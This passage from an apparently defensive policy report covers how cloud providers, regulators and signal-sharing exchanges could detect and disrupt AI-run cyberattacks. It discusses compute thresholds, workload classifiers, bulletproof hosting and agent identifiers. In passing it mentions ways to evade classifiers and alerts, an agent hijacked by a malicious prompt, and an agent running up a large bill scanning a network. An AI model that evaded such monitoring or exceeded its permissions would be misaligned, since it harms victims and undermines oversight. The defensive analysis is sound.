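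Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and account suspensions highly feasible, because providers already do both. But a provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data, so it can't block one dangerous model while allowing others, which would be one of the most useful defenses against an attack. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove details like which model they are running without revealing anything else.

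### Forty years to reach the threshold

Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that, 200 H100s perform:

200 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

Reaching the threshold would take them:

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁶) = 1.25 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 40 years

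Two hundred GPUs is well within the "tens to hundreds" that Ee and colleagues expect a very capable AI attacker to need. The table compares this with the earlier 16-GPU example and with a cluster large enough to reach the threshold in three months.

| H100s | Calculations in a month | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 × 10²² | about 500 years |
| 200 | 2.1 × 10²³ | about 40 years |
| 32,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | about 3 months |

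These figures probably overstate what an attacker would use, because GPUs that are generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The total can also be estimated by counting tokens. A model performs roughly two calculations per token for each parameter it uses. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 10¹¹ calculations per token. If 100 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second for a year, they would use about 1.5 × 10²² calculations. Agents also read a lot of text, but even if that made the total 100 times larger, the total would be under 2% of the threshold.

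Egan and Heim's threshold is lower, but an attacker renting 200 H100s would still take about seven years to reach it. At Lambda's price of $3.99 an hour per GPU, the rental costs about $583,000 a month, and the attacker would have to spend $50 million.

### Telling training from inference

To enforce a rule about training, a regulator has to know which chips are training a model. Workload classification identifies the type of work from outward signs, such as power use, without reading the customer's data. It can distinguish training from inference because inference only produces an output, while training also involves calculating how each parameter contributed to the error and then updating the parameters.

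Heim and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy. They warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

More recent classifiers do better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a system that uses nine readings NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. In tests on nine types of GPU, it separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a 3.06% false-positive rate. At that rate, a provider with 10,000 inference jobs would wrongly classify about 300 of them as training. The system did less well against some kinds of disguised training.

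A company that controls its own GPUs could falsify these readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would measure their own activity, giving more confidence that a report was genuine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around a GPU's power supply. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models their classifier had not seen. But they tested only one GPU, and an inspector would need physical access to each machine.

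Another approach is to record a customer's permitted work and flag anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one GPU running a small model. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for every GPU, a provider with 100,000 of them would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson also found that an operator could evade detection by secretly training a model while the inspector recorded the permitted work.

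Inspectors could also look for large training runs by measuring the power use of a whole data centre. The GPUs in a large training run work in step, so their combined power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Using simulated data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. An attacker's inference lacks this rhythm and uses far less power. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, or roughly 0.01% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre.

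Even a perfect classifier would not catch an attacker who runs a downloaded model, because it would correctly label the work as inference, which many legitimate customers also run. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference. Comparing the work with the customer's declaration would not help either, because the attacker could honestly declare inference.

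Classifying workloads might be more useful for finding stolen accounts. If a university's account had only trained models and then began running inference around the clock, the provider could ask the university whether it recognised the work. No one appears to have tested classifiers for this purpose, and they could raise false alarms because researchers often change what they do with their GPUs.

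The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it answers, so a limit on training covers less of what makes the model capable. It also finds that researchers have not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

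### Chip location and remote access

Chip location checks are meant to catch smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains a method that uses trusted servers in known places. A server sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

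A location check might reveal that an attacker had built a private cluster from smuggled chips, but it would miss one who rented GPUs from an ordinary provider in Virginia, because those chips would be where they were supposed to be. It would also miss the cheap servers that carry an attack's traffic, because they don't contain these chips.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would tighten controls on chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts differ on what that version would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from another House committee, says it would require location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and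 would accept some existing security practices instead.

By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips. The White House had added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to keep both measures in the final defence bill, which still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

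The Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing as an export, so its export controls generally don't apply when a foreign company uses American chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate this access and require licences for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

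On 16 November, without waiting for the bill, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, that requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

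The November rule is the most useful of these measures for tracing attackers, because it could produce records of who used a rented chip. But it is meant to keep advanced computing from particular countries, so a criminal posing as a start-up in Singapore might not trigger the requirement to identify end users. A criminal who needed only a virtual private server would have no reason to use controlled chips.

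### Lower thresholds or rules about behaviour

Governments could lower the threshold until it covered the computing an attacker needs. A rule based on quantity is clear, and Heim and colleagues note that customers can hardly falsify the billing data it relies on. Providers would also ask about GPUs, which attackers can't disguise as easily as their identities.

The threshold would have to be about 1.7 × 10²² calculations, roughly 6,000 times lower than 10²⁶, to catch an attacker who used 16 H100s for a month. Suppose a provider rents out 100,000 H100s. It could serve only three customers who needed 32,000 each, but 500 who needed 200 each, or 6,250 who needed 16 each. If a full investigation took one working day per customer, checking all 6,250 would occupy 25 people for a year. Almost all of them would be start-ups, researchers and ordinary companies.

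An attacker could still avoid the lower threshold by stopping sooner, choosing a smaller or hosted model, or dividing copies among providers. The lower a government sets the threshold, the more ordinary customers it would burden to catch the remaining attackers.

The alternative is to base checks on behaviour rather than quantity. Egan and Heim already want providers to notice when a large customer's use doesn't match its stated purpose, and a government could extend this to smaller customers. Suppose a customer says it runs a public chatbot, but all the requests to its GPUs come from three rented servers. A provider could see this from network records without reading any messages. Such rules could also cover cheap servers, such as when a supposed online shop starts scanning government networks.

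Suspicious behaviour is harder to define and prove than the number of calculations a customer runs. Legitimate activity can also look suspicious. A chatbot company might send all its users' requests through three of its own servers, and someone probing an online shop for weaknesses might be a security tester the shop hired. Monitoring every account would intrude on far more people than investigating a few large ones. If regulators published the exact behaviour that triggered a check, attackers would avoid it, but if they kept it secret, honest customers would struggle to challenge a mistake.

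Customer behaviour seems a better trigger than a very low compute threshold, because it can reveal misuse at any scale and gives the provider something specific to ask about. But most flagged customers would probably still be innocent.

### Why training is easier to control

Heim and colleagues argue that training is an especially practical stage to monitor because it needs so much computing. Frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips, usually in one place and connected by fast networks. Egan and Heim add that customers this large normally have to negotiate with a provider's sales staff, so the provider knows about them in advance. A provider can thoroughly investigate three such customers, but not thousands who rent two servers each.

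Oversight of training could reduce cyberattacks indirectly. Egan and Heim suggest that computing providers could check whether a developer follows required safety practices before giving it access. If those practices included testing a model's hacking abilities before release, the developer might add safeguards or decide not to publish the model's files. A single decision not to publish could affect every attacker who would otherwise have downloaded the model.

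But these controls don't affect capable models that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also adapt a released model with very little computing. Training takes about three times as many calculations per token as inference, so training DeepSeek V4 Pro on another 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

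## Would attackers move to providers that do not check?

Some attackers would, and many criminals already rent from hosts that ask them nothing. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google examined their customers closely, an attacker could rent from a seller that didn't, while honest customers stayed and dealt with the forms and delays. Criminologists call such a move displacement. It could leave defenders worse off, because a lax seller keeps fewer records and may not answer police requests.

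This objection holds only if attackers can find another seller and would lose little by moving. They can easily find other sellers of cheap servers, but it is less clear that they can find others offering large groups of GPUs, or that they would lose little by moving.

### Hosts that sell to criminals

Bulletproof hosts are firms that knowingly rent to criminals and ignore abuse complaints. One of them, Virtualine, told a user of a criminal forum that customers were welcome to use its service for phishing, card fraud, spam and port scanning, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). In March 2026 it advertised an additional protection plan under which, if the police asked about a customer, Virtualine would move the customer's servers to another shell company and switch them back on.

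Bulletproof hosts once relied on their own machines in countries with weak laws. Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge* describes a shift to disposable virtual servers inside legitimate hosting networks, where criminals blend in with ordinary customers and can change addresses quickly.

A provider that does not check its customers can resell machines from one that does. Suppose a bulletproof host sets up a shell company that rents 50 machines from an ordinary data centre and divides each into ten virtual servers. The company has genuine registration papers and a good payment record. If the data centre checked its customer's identity, it would find only the shell company, and not the up to 500 customers renting the virtual servers. The proposed US rule would make foreign resellers check their own customers, but a bulletproof host would have a strong incentive to fake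 the results.

In November 2025, cyber agencies from six countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint guidance on bulletproof hosts, *Bulletproof Defense* (CISA, 2025). They warn that these hosts increasingly resell infrastructure leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know about it. They advise internet service providers to ask new customers for proof of identity and bank details, which a one-cent payment can confirm. They also suggest making customers send a verification code rather than receive one, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can only receive messages.

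The agencies also want defenders to filter traffic from known malicious addresses. Blocking a host's whole network would be simpler, but it often fails. Every large network on the internet has an identifying number, and CISA notes that a bulletproof host can get a new number within two to five business days and move its addresses to it. If the host leases space inside a legitimate network, blocking that network also cuts off its honest customers.

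The agencies hope that filtering will push some criminals back to legitimate providers, which respond to complaints and police requests. If attackers face only strict customer checks, they can move to a lax host. If they also face filtering, they have to choose between a lax host whose addresses many victims block and a legitimate provider that may report them. Customer checks are therefore likely to achieve more alongside filtering than without it.

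### After the sanctions and seizures

Governments have acted against several of these hosts since 2025, and the hosts have usually tried to keep operating under another name. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host, and four of its leaders on 1 July 2025, according to TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025). Nineteen days later, the security company Silent Push detected blocks of Aeza's addresses moving to a network run by Hypercore. The American and British governments sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza in November, four months after the move was detected, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot*.

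Stark Industries, a host that Russian-backed hackers often used, had even more time. The European Union sanctioned its owners in May 2025, about 12 days after the news leaked. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reports that the owners moved many of their addresses to a new Moldovan company with the same phone number as the old one. Other assets went to a Dutch company, WorkTitans.

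A year later, Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that customers then received a message saying their data was lost. One of the men denied intending to evade sanctions and said that the equipment and customers had changed hands before the sanctions appeared. The Record notes that the Dutch authorities did not name the suspects or their companies. Journalists connected the case to WorkTitans.

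The FBI seized Virtualine's main domain in October 2026. Within hours, Virtualine published an open letter on another domain saying it could rebrand in a day or less, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). The Dutch police probably did it more harm. They seized dozens of its servers from a data centre in Limburg, which took hundreds of virtual servers offline, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Parts of Virtualine's network stayed reachable, but from much less of the internet.

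Sanctions against a named hosting company do little if the people behind it keep its machines and internet addresses. Recorded Future (2025) explains that controlling blocks of addresses lets such hosts rebrand and create new companies quickly. Seizing the machines interrupts customers' operations and gives the police a list of names to investigate. But a seizure can take a year to arrange, and an AI-run attack may need its servers for only a few days.

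Help Net Security also reports that 50 bulletproof hosts lost their network numbers in 12 months, by Silent Push's count. This is evidence that such hosts are under considerable pressure, but also that there are many of them. Some of the 50 may be back in business, since getting a replacement number takes only days.

Attackers who leave the large clouds have options besides hosts that advertise to criminals. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, a proxy service run by a publicly traded Israeli company. Security firms had connected it to a network of at least two million hijacked devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). The same month, the United States sanctioned First VPN Service, which had helped ransomware groups hide where they were. European police had taken down its infrastructure in May, according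 to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

Some criminals stay with ordinary providers. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized a cloud account that subsidiaries of Huione, a Cambodian conglomerate, had allegedly used in laundering the proceeds of fraud. IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026) says the account hosted the subsidiaries' backend infrastructure. Seizing it would have been much harder if the host ignored court orders, which is a good reason not to drive every criminal away from respectable providers.

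### Studies of takedowns

These cases show how hosts respond, but not whether crime falls afterwards. The best measurements concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of booter seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023, using records of millions of attacks, web traffic data (including visits to the seized sites), and conversations on criminal forums and Telegram.

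More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day. All of those seized in the second wave returned, after a median of two days. But the returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave and hardly at all after the second. The overall effect lasted about six weeks at most.

The booter sellers moved almost at once, but many of their customers did not follow. Booters attract many young and unskilled customers, who may give up when a familiar site disappears. A state-backed group would probably look harder for a new host, so the fall in attacks is likely to overstate how much a seizure would reduce AI-run espionage.

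A hosting takedown can have a larger effect when criminals depend on one company. In November 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company that criminals used to control several large spam networks. Spam worldwide fell by more than half and took about four months to return to its earlier level.

Few hosts today would be hard for attackers to replace. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the internal databases of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host whose servers the police had seized. MaxiDed worked as a marketplace where merchants resold servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. It offered more servers than customers wanted, so it would have lost little if a few of those companies had refused to supply it.

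MaxiDed's profit margins were very slim, and Noroozian and colleagues concluded that even a small increase in costs might have made the business unsustainable. Customer checks could raise costs even if they detected no attacks. If every data centre required a verified company and a deposit, a reseller would have to pay again each time it lost a shell company. The study covers only one host, though, and others may be more profitable.

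After German police closed Hydra, a Russian-language market for drugs and hacking services, in early April 2022, twelve rivals may have handled roughly a quarter less trade per month than Hydra had. TRM Labs' *The Takedown of Garantex* gives a less encouraging comparison, in which the rivals handled about 24% more trade in five months than Hydra had in the first five months of the year. The lower monthly figure assumes that year was 2022, when Hydra was open for only about three of those months.

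### What a smaller host reveals

The earlier example helps to show how displacement affects detection. It had 100 attackers among 1,000,000 accounts, and a detector that caught 90% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest customers. Suppose stricter checks drive 80 of those attackers to a small host, where they are among 10,000 customers in total.

| Where the detector is used | Attackers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Precision |
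|---|---|---|---|
| Large provider, before the move | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Large provider, after the move | 18 | 9,999 | 0.2% |
| Small host, after the move | 72 | 99 | 42% |

The objection is right about the burden on honest customers, because the large provider still inconveniences about 10,000 of them and now catches only 18 attackers. But the attackers who moved are much easier to pick out, because they make up a far larger share of customers at the small host than they did at the large provider.

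A bulletproof host won't run the detector, so outsiders have to monitor its traffic. A hospital that never receives legitimate traffic from a small foreign host can block or inspect everything from that host's addresses. It can't do the same with Amazon, because it also receives legitimate traffic from Amazon's addresses.

Outsiders can also look for bulletproof hosts inside legitimate networks. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, trained a classifier to find blocks of addresses that legitimate networks had passed on to such hosts. In tests it found 98% of the malicious blocks, and only 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were innocent. That precision depends partly on how many malicious blocks the test data contained, so it might be lower in everyday use. A more cautious version still found 39,000 suspicious blocks in a scan of the whole internet.

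Proxies weaken this advantage. If an attacker sends traffic from a bulletproof server through a hijacked home router, the victim sees only the router's IP address. Blocking the bulletproof host then has no effect on the attack, although investigators may still find the server by other means.

### Renting GPUs with cryptocurrency

Attackers can also get GPUs through decentralised computing marketplaces, such as Akash, Golem and Hyperbolic, where owners rent their hardware to strangers. Customers can pay in cryptocurrency from a wallet, which software can create without a bank or an identity document. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, the March 2026 paper, describes these marketplaces as a small source of computing, but one of the easiest for an AI agent to buy from.

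Payment protocols for software make the purchase even easier. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, developed one called x402. When a program requests a paid service, the service replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a payment attached. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The program does not need an account with the seller or a payment card. Coinbase has suggested that agents could use x402 to pay for the computing that runs their own models.

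x402 removes a serious obstacle for an agent because it does not include the kind of identity check that models struggled with in AISI's tests. A seller can add its own check, and exchanges generally have to identify people who convert ordinary money into cryptocurrency. But someone who already has cryptocurrency in a private wallet can avoid the exchange.

There seems to be no independent survey of the identity checks these marketplaces made in late 2026. The larger ones are more likely to check identities, because they want business customers and are easier for regulators to reach. If they do, an attacker who insisted on anonymity would be limited to the smaller ones.

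Supply is already limited. Hyperbolic says it has hundreds of H100s, while a single large data centre can hold tens of thousands of GPUs. If a marketplace had 300 H100s, the 16 in the earlier worked example would be about 5% of them, and the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 would be 21%. If other customers were already renting 90%, which is plausible during a shortage, only 30 would be free.

Even those 30 might not be enough for the smaller of these orders, because the GPUs running one copy of a model have to work closely together, and 30 available chips belonging to ten owners in ten cities can't do that. The judgement that this route is easy but small still looks right for the largest models. Supply is much less of a constraint for a model that fits on three H100s. An attacker who pays for a hosted model avoids the shortage altogether, though the host can then read the requests.

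### What the payments reveal

Paying in cryptocurrency avoids some identity checks but usually leaves a public record. The hosting provider Virtualine offered Bitcoin addresses and suggested that customers could use them without their payments being flagged as criminal. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that blockchain analysts at TRM Labs still attributed nearly 44% of Virtualine's direct payments in 2026 to a Russian drug marketplace, nearly 17% to a sextortion scheme and almost 13% to a service that disguises the origin of cryptocurrency.

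Even at a host that openly sought criminals, only about 10% of the identifiable money came from ransomware, malware and other cybercrime services, the kinds of crime that an AI-run attack would most resemble. These shares also depend on TRM Labs knowing who controls each address, and a new wallet has no history from which to identify its owner.

Payment records could still provide an early warning. Before starting a server, a marketplace could compare the customer's wallet address with lists of addresses linked to theft or ransomware, and refuse the order if it finds a match. This check does not require the customer's name. If the customer pays in a stablecoin, the company that issues the coins can often freeze them as well.

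Attackers can try to launder their money before paying a provider. After North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, they laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours. The rent for 16 H100s is tiny by comparison, so a group with that much skill would have little trouble paying it with money that looked clean. An attacker who steals a cloud account makes no payment that could be traced.

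### Scarce chips and plentiful servers

Pushing attackers to providers that do not check may be worthwhile if those providers are few, expensive, short of GPUs, and easy to watch or block. Some of this is true of computing for AI models. Public accounts of Aeza, Stark and Virtualine mention servers, domains and proxies, but not large groups of GPUs. A server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a raid like the Dutch one could ruin a criminal host that owned many of them. Such a host would do better to rent GPUs under a shell company's name, but it would then be renting from a legitimate seller that could check.

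An attacker who needs GPUs would more likely move to an ordinary GPU cloud that asks customers few questions, perhaps in another country. Leaving the largest clouds would not necessarily cost the attacker more. In the price comparison cited earlier, 16 H100s cost nearly four times as much at Oracle as on the cheapest tier at Runpod, a much smaller company. The comparison does not measure how carefully either company checks its customers.

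Checks on cheap servers, however, are unlikely to leave an attacker without one, because there are so many sellers and each server costs so little. Suppose strict checks tripled the price an attacker pays, from $10 to $30 a month. An operation with 20 servers would spend an extra $400 a month, which is trivial for anyone who can afford $46,600 for GPUs. The checks can still make attackers use addresses that are easier to block, and can leave records for investigators.

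A check on GPU rentals is harder to avoid if nearly every seller makes it. Far fewer companies rent out H100s than rent out ordinary servers, so an agreement among most H100 sellers to run checks is at least conceivable. A government worried about attackers switching providers would probably gain more from modest checks at all the GPU clouds it can reach than from very strict checks at the three largest.

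## Who could connect the signals, and what should follow a warning?

No single company is well placed to connect the signals of an AI-run attack. An attacker might rent GPUs from one firm, cheap servers from another and domains from a registrar, and use a commercial model for the hardest steps. The GPU cloud would see a start-up running a model, the registrar would see someone buying a few domains, and the payment company would see small bills. An exchange where these companies share signals could connect them, but nobody appears to have built one for this purpose.

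Fraud investigators already have this problem. PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing* describes a scam in which a bank notices fake transfer requests, a telecoms company notices odd text messages, and a search engine notices new domains that imitate well-known brands. Each firm uses what it sees to protect its own users, but almost none share that information with the others.

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed an identifier for AI agents, a common format for alerts and an exchange for signals. All three could help firms connect the signals.

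### Identifiers for agents

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents when it contacts a service. It contains a lasting identification number, which the service should ideally be able to check cryptographically. Mittelsteadt and colleagues would attach further details to the number:

- the agent's developer, its hosting company, and the person or organisation that authorised it
- any agent that started it, and any agents it has started
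- its model, tools and permissions

A registry would issue the identifiers, update them and revoke those of hijacked agents. The service that an agent contacts would check the agent's identifier. In one hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer, whose server checks the agent's signature against the registry. The agent then starts requesting old patient records, which its permissions don't cover. The insurer blocks it, warns other health organisations and contacts the hospital, which discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

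Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, but a cloud provider could make the same check when an agent orders servers. If an agent with permission to write reports ordered 16 H100s, the provider could ask the agent's operator before filling the order. This might have prevented the $6,531 AWS bill that an agent ran up while scanning a hobbyists' network.

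Identifiers would be much less useful against criminals. An attacker who runs a downloaded model has no reason to register the agent, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most such agents will carry no identifier. A missing identifier could justify closer checks only once most legitimate agents have one. Attackers could also steal identifiers or keep changing them, and an agent that uses an ordinary web browser may look like a person.

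Parts of this proposal already exist. By May 2026, Microsoft, Okta and the network company Cloudflare had forms of agent identification, though these were not fully compatible. Cloudflare's version confirms which operator is responsible for an agent, but not what the agent is allowed to do.

### A common format for alerts

AI developers already publish reports on attacks that misuse their models, but the reports vary in what they include. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 did not explain how the company measured AI's 80 to 90% share of the work, or whether that figure counted the human effort of building the attack framework. They propose a standard set of fields for such reports.

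| Part of the alert | Contents |
|---|---|
| General | Affected platforms, likely impact, severity, possible remedies, references, details of the alert itself |
| Model and set-up | Exact model version, how the attacker got around its safeguards, the software coordinating the agents, any hijacked agents, the degree of automation |
| Technical traces (low priority) | Internet addresses, domain names, fingerprints of malicious files |
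| Behaviour (high priority) | Attack techniques, tools used, typical sequences of actions |

The priorities reflect how easily an attacker can change each signal. An attacker can get a new internet address in minutes, but developing a new way of attacking takes much more work.

That ranking makes sense for a victim's network, but less sense for a company that rents out servers. A host sees little of how its customers' attacks work, but it can quickly search its records for an address or a domain. For early warning, sellers would need to get the data that the standard ranks lowest within hours. Attackers can also read public alerts, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that agents may read them and adapt.

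They want an industry group to write the standard first and established standards bodies to take it over later. The US government has taken a smaller step in this direction. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026) reports that CISA added MITRE's ATT&CK vocabulary to its incident form in November, so that its staff can find links between attacks that look unrelated. But organisations fill in the form after an incident, which is usually long after the attacker rented the servers.

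### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

The most ambitious proposal is the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), an industry-led body that would collect signals about attacking agents, send alerts and coordinate action against them. Its members would be AI developers, including smaller ones, and cloud providers from many countries.

Members might have to share raw records almost immediately, because a summary written a week later may not show that requests at two companies were part of the same operation. In a design by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, sensors would monitor the gateways through which customers' requests reach each member's systems. The design is based on CRISP, a programme in which electricity companies automatically send network data to a central team of analysts. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market.

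The proposed membership does not specifically include payment companies or domain registrars, so the ACE could miss much of what an attacker buys. Other exchanges could fill some of the gap. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* lists the Beacon Network, which flags suspicious cryptocurrency wallets, and Domain Trust, through which registrars and hosting companies share data on malicious domains. Connecting the ACE to both would probably be quicker than recruiting all their members.

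The main model for the ACE is the Global Signal Exchange, a British non-profit that deals with scams. According to Google Cloud's *Let's stop chasing ghosts*, the exchange started in January 2025 with 40 million web addresses and domains, and later passed 1 billion signals from more than 50 sources. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that about 60% of the signals shared were new to the companies receiving them. SecurityBrief US describes a case in which investigators used a small batch of shared data to find almost 50,000 accounts and 5,000 cloned bank websites that nobody had previously connected.

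These results are encouraging, but they measure signals and links rather than crimes prevented, and Google helped found the exchange. Scams also suit this approach unusually well. A cloned bank website is plainly malicious, and scammers reuse the same material thousands of times. An AI-run espionage campaign may use 20 accounts that share one or two details, and a company has no reason to report any of them until it suspects something.

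Security companies also exchange data on attacks. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, Brown (2026) says his company, Trinity Cyber, sends several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of such companies.

By December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had set up the ACE. The closest project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of an NVIDIA-led alliance proposed on 4 August. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and notify anyone affected. SAFE could spread lessons from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but as drafted it would not compare customers' accounts during an attack.

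The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information on AI threats. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think the ACE could grow out of this centre, but worry that companies would be reluctant to give chat logs to a government-run body.

### From one flagged account to a linked operation

A hypothetical case shows what an exchange would need to do. A GPU cloud flags a week-old account that has rented 16 H100s. The customer says it runs a public chatbot, but every request to the GPUs comes from the same three servers at another company. That could be innocent, so the GPU cloud leaves the account open and sends the three servers' addresses to an exchange.

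| Party | What it sees alone | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cloud | A start-up running a model | The addresses of the three servers |
| Hosting company | Cheap servers, paid for on time | The three servers accept the same login key as nine others, two of which have scanned water companies |
| Payment company | Small payments on two cards | Both cards draw on one bank account, which also paid a domain registrar |
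| Domain registrar | An order for four domains | One domain imitates a water company's staff login page |
| AI developer | Questions about a common remote-access program | The questions came from one of the 12 servers |
| Water company | A few failed logins | It uses that program and has not hired anyone to test its security |

Together, the companies have linked a GPU account, 12 servers, four domains and an AI account to a likely target. The water company's answer is especially important because everything else could be part of an authorised security test.

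The signals in this case can be connected because the attacker made mistakes. Separate login keys and unrelated payment cards would have prevented this. Some matches are also much weaker evidence than others. If 400 of the hosting company's customers start their servers from the same public disk image, a match on that image connects the attacker to 399 others. A matching login key is better evidence, although a contractor who manages servers for several clients may use one key for all of them.

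The companies could start by comparing server addresses and coded versions of card details without exchanging customers' names, and leave the names to the police.

### Graded responses

A provider has many options between ignoring a warning and closing an account. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention some, such as stricter logging, rate limits and ending a customer's workloads, but leave disruption mostly to later research. The table orders the main options roughly by how much they could harm an honest customer. The evidence suggested for each is a judgement that takes into account that most warnings would probably be false.

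| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving records | A specific suspicion | The provider keeps more personal data |
| Asking for more verification | An unusual sign-up or order | A stolen identity may pass |
| Lowering the quota | The same, while a check continues | Cheap servers fit within a low quota |
| Throttling traffic | Unexplained scanning | An honest service slows down, and an attacker may notice |
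| Warning likely victims | Traffic aimed at a particular organisation | An attacker already inside the victim's network may read the warning |
| Suspending the account | Several linked signals, or a victim's confirmation | An honest customer's service stops |
| Cutting power to a cluster | An attack that nobody can stop through software | Other customers may lose service, and evidence in memory disappears |

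The provider should preserve evidence before any suspension. It can copy the disks and save the logs and, where possible, the machines' memory. A GPU server's memory may contain the model and its latest instructions, but this memory is lost when the machine shuts down. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone*, a commentary on companies' own agents, also recommends saving outside material, such as web pages that an agent read, because it can change or disappear.

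A warning to a likely victim can simply be a list of addresses to block, without the customer's name. If the suspicion is wrong, this does the customer little harm.

Providers may also have to decide whether to tell the authorities. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which could include an attack on a hospital. In the United States, a pending rule would require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. The duty to report would begin with an incident, so a suspicious order for GPUs would not trigger it.

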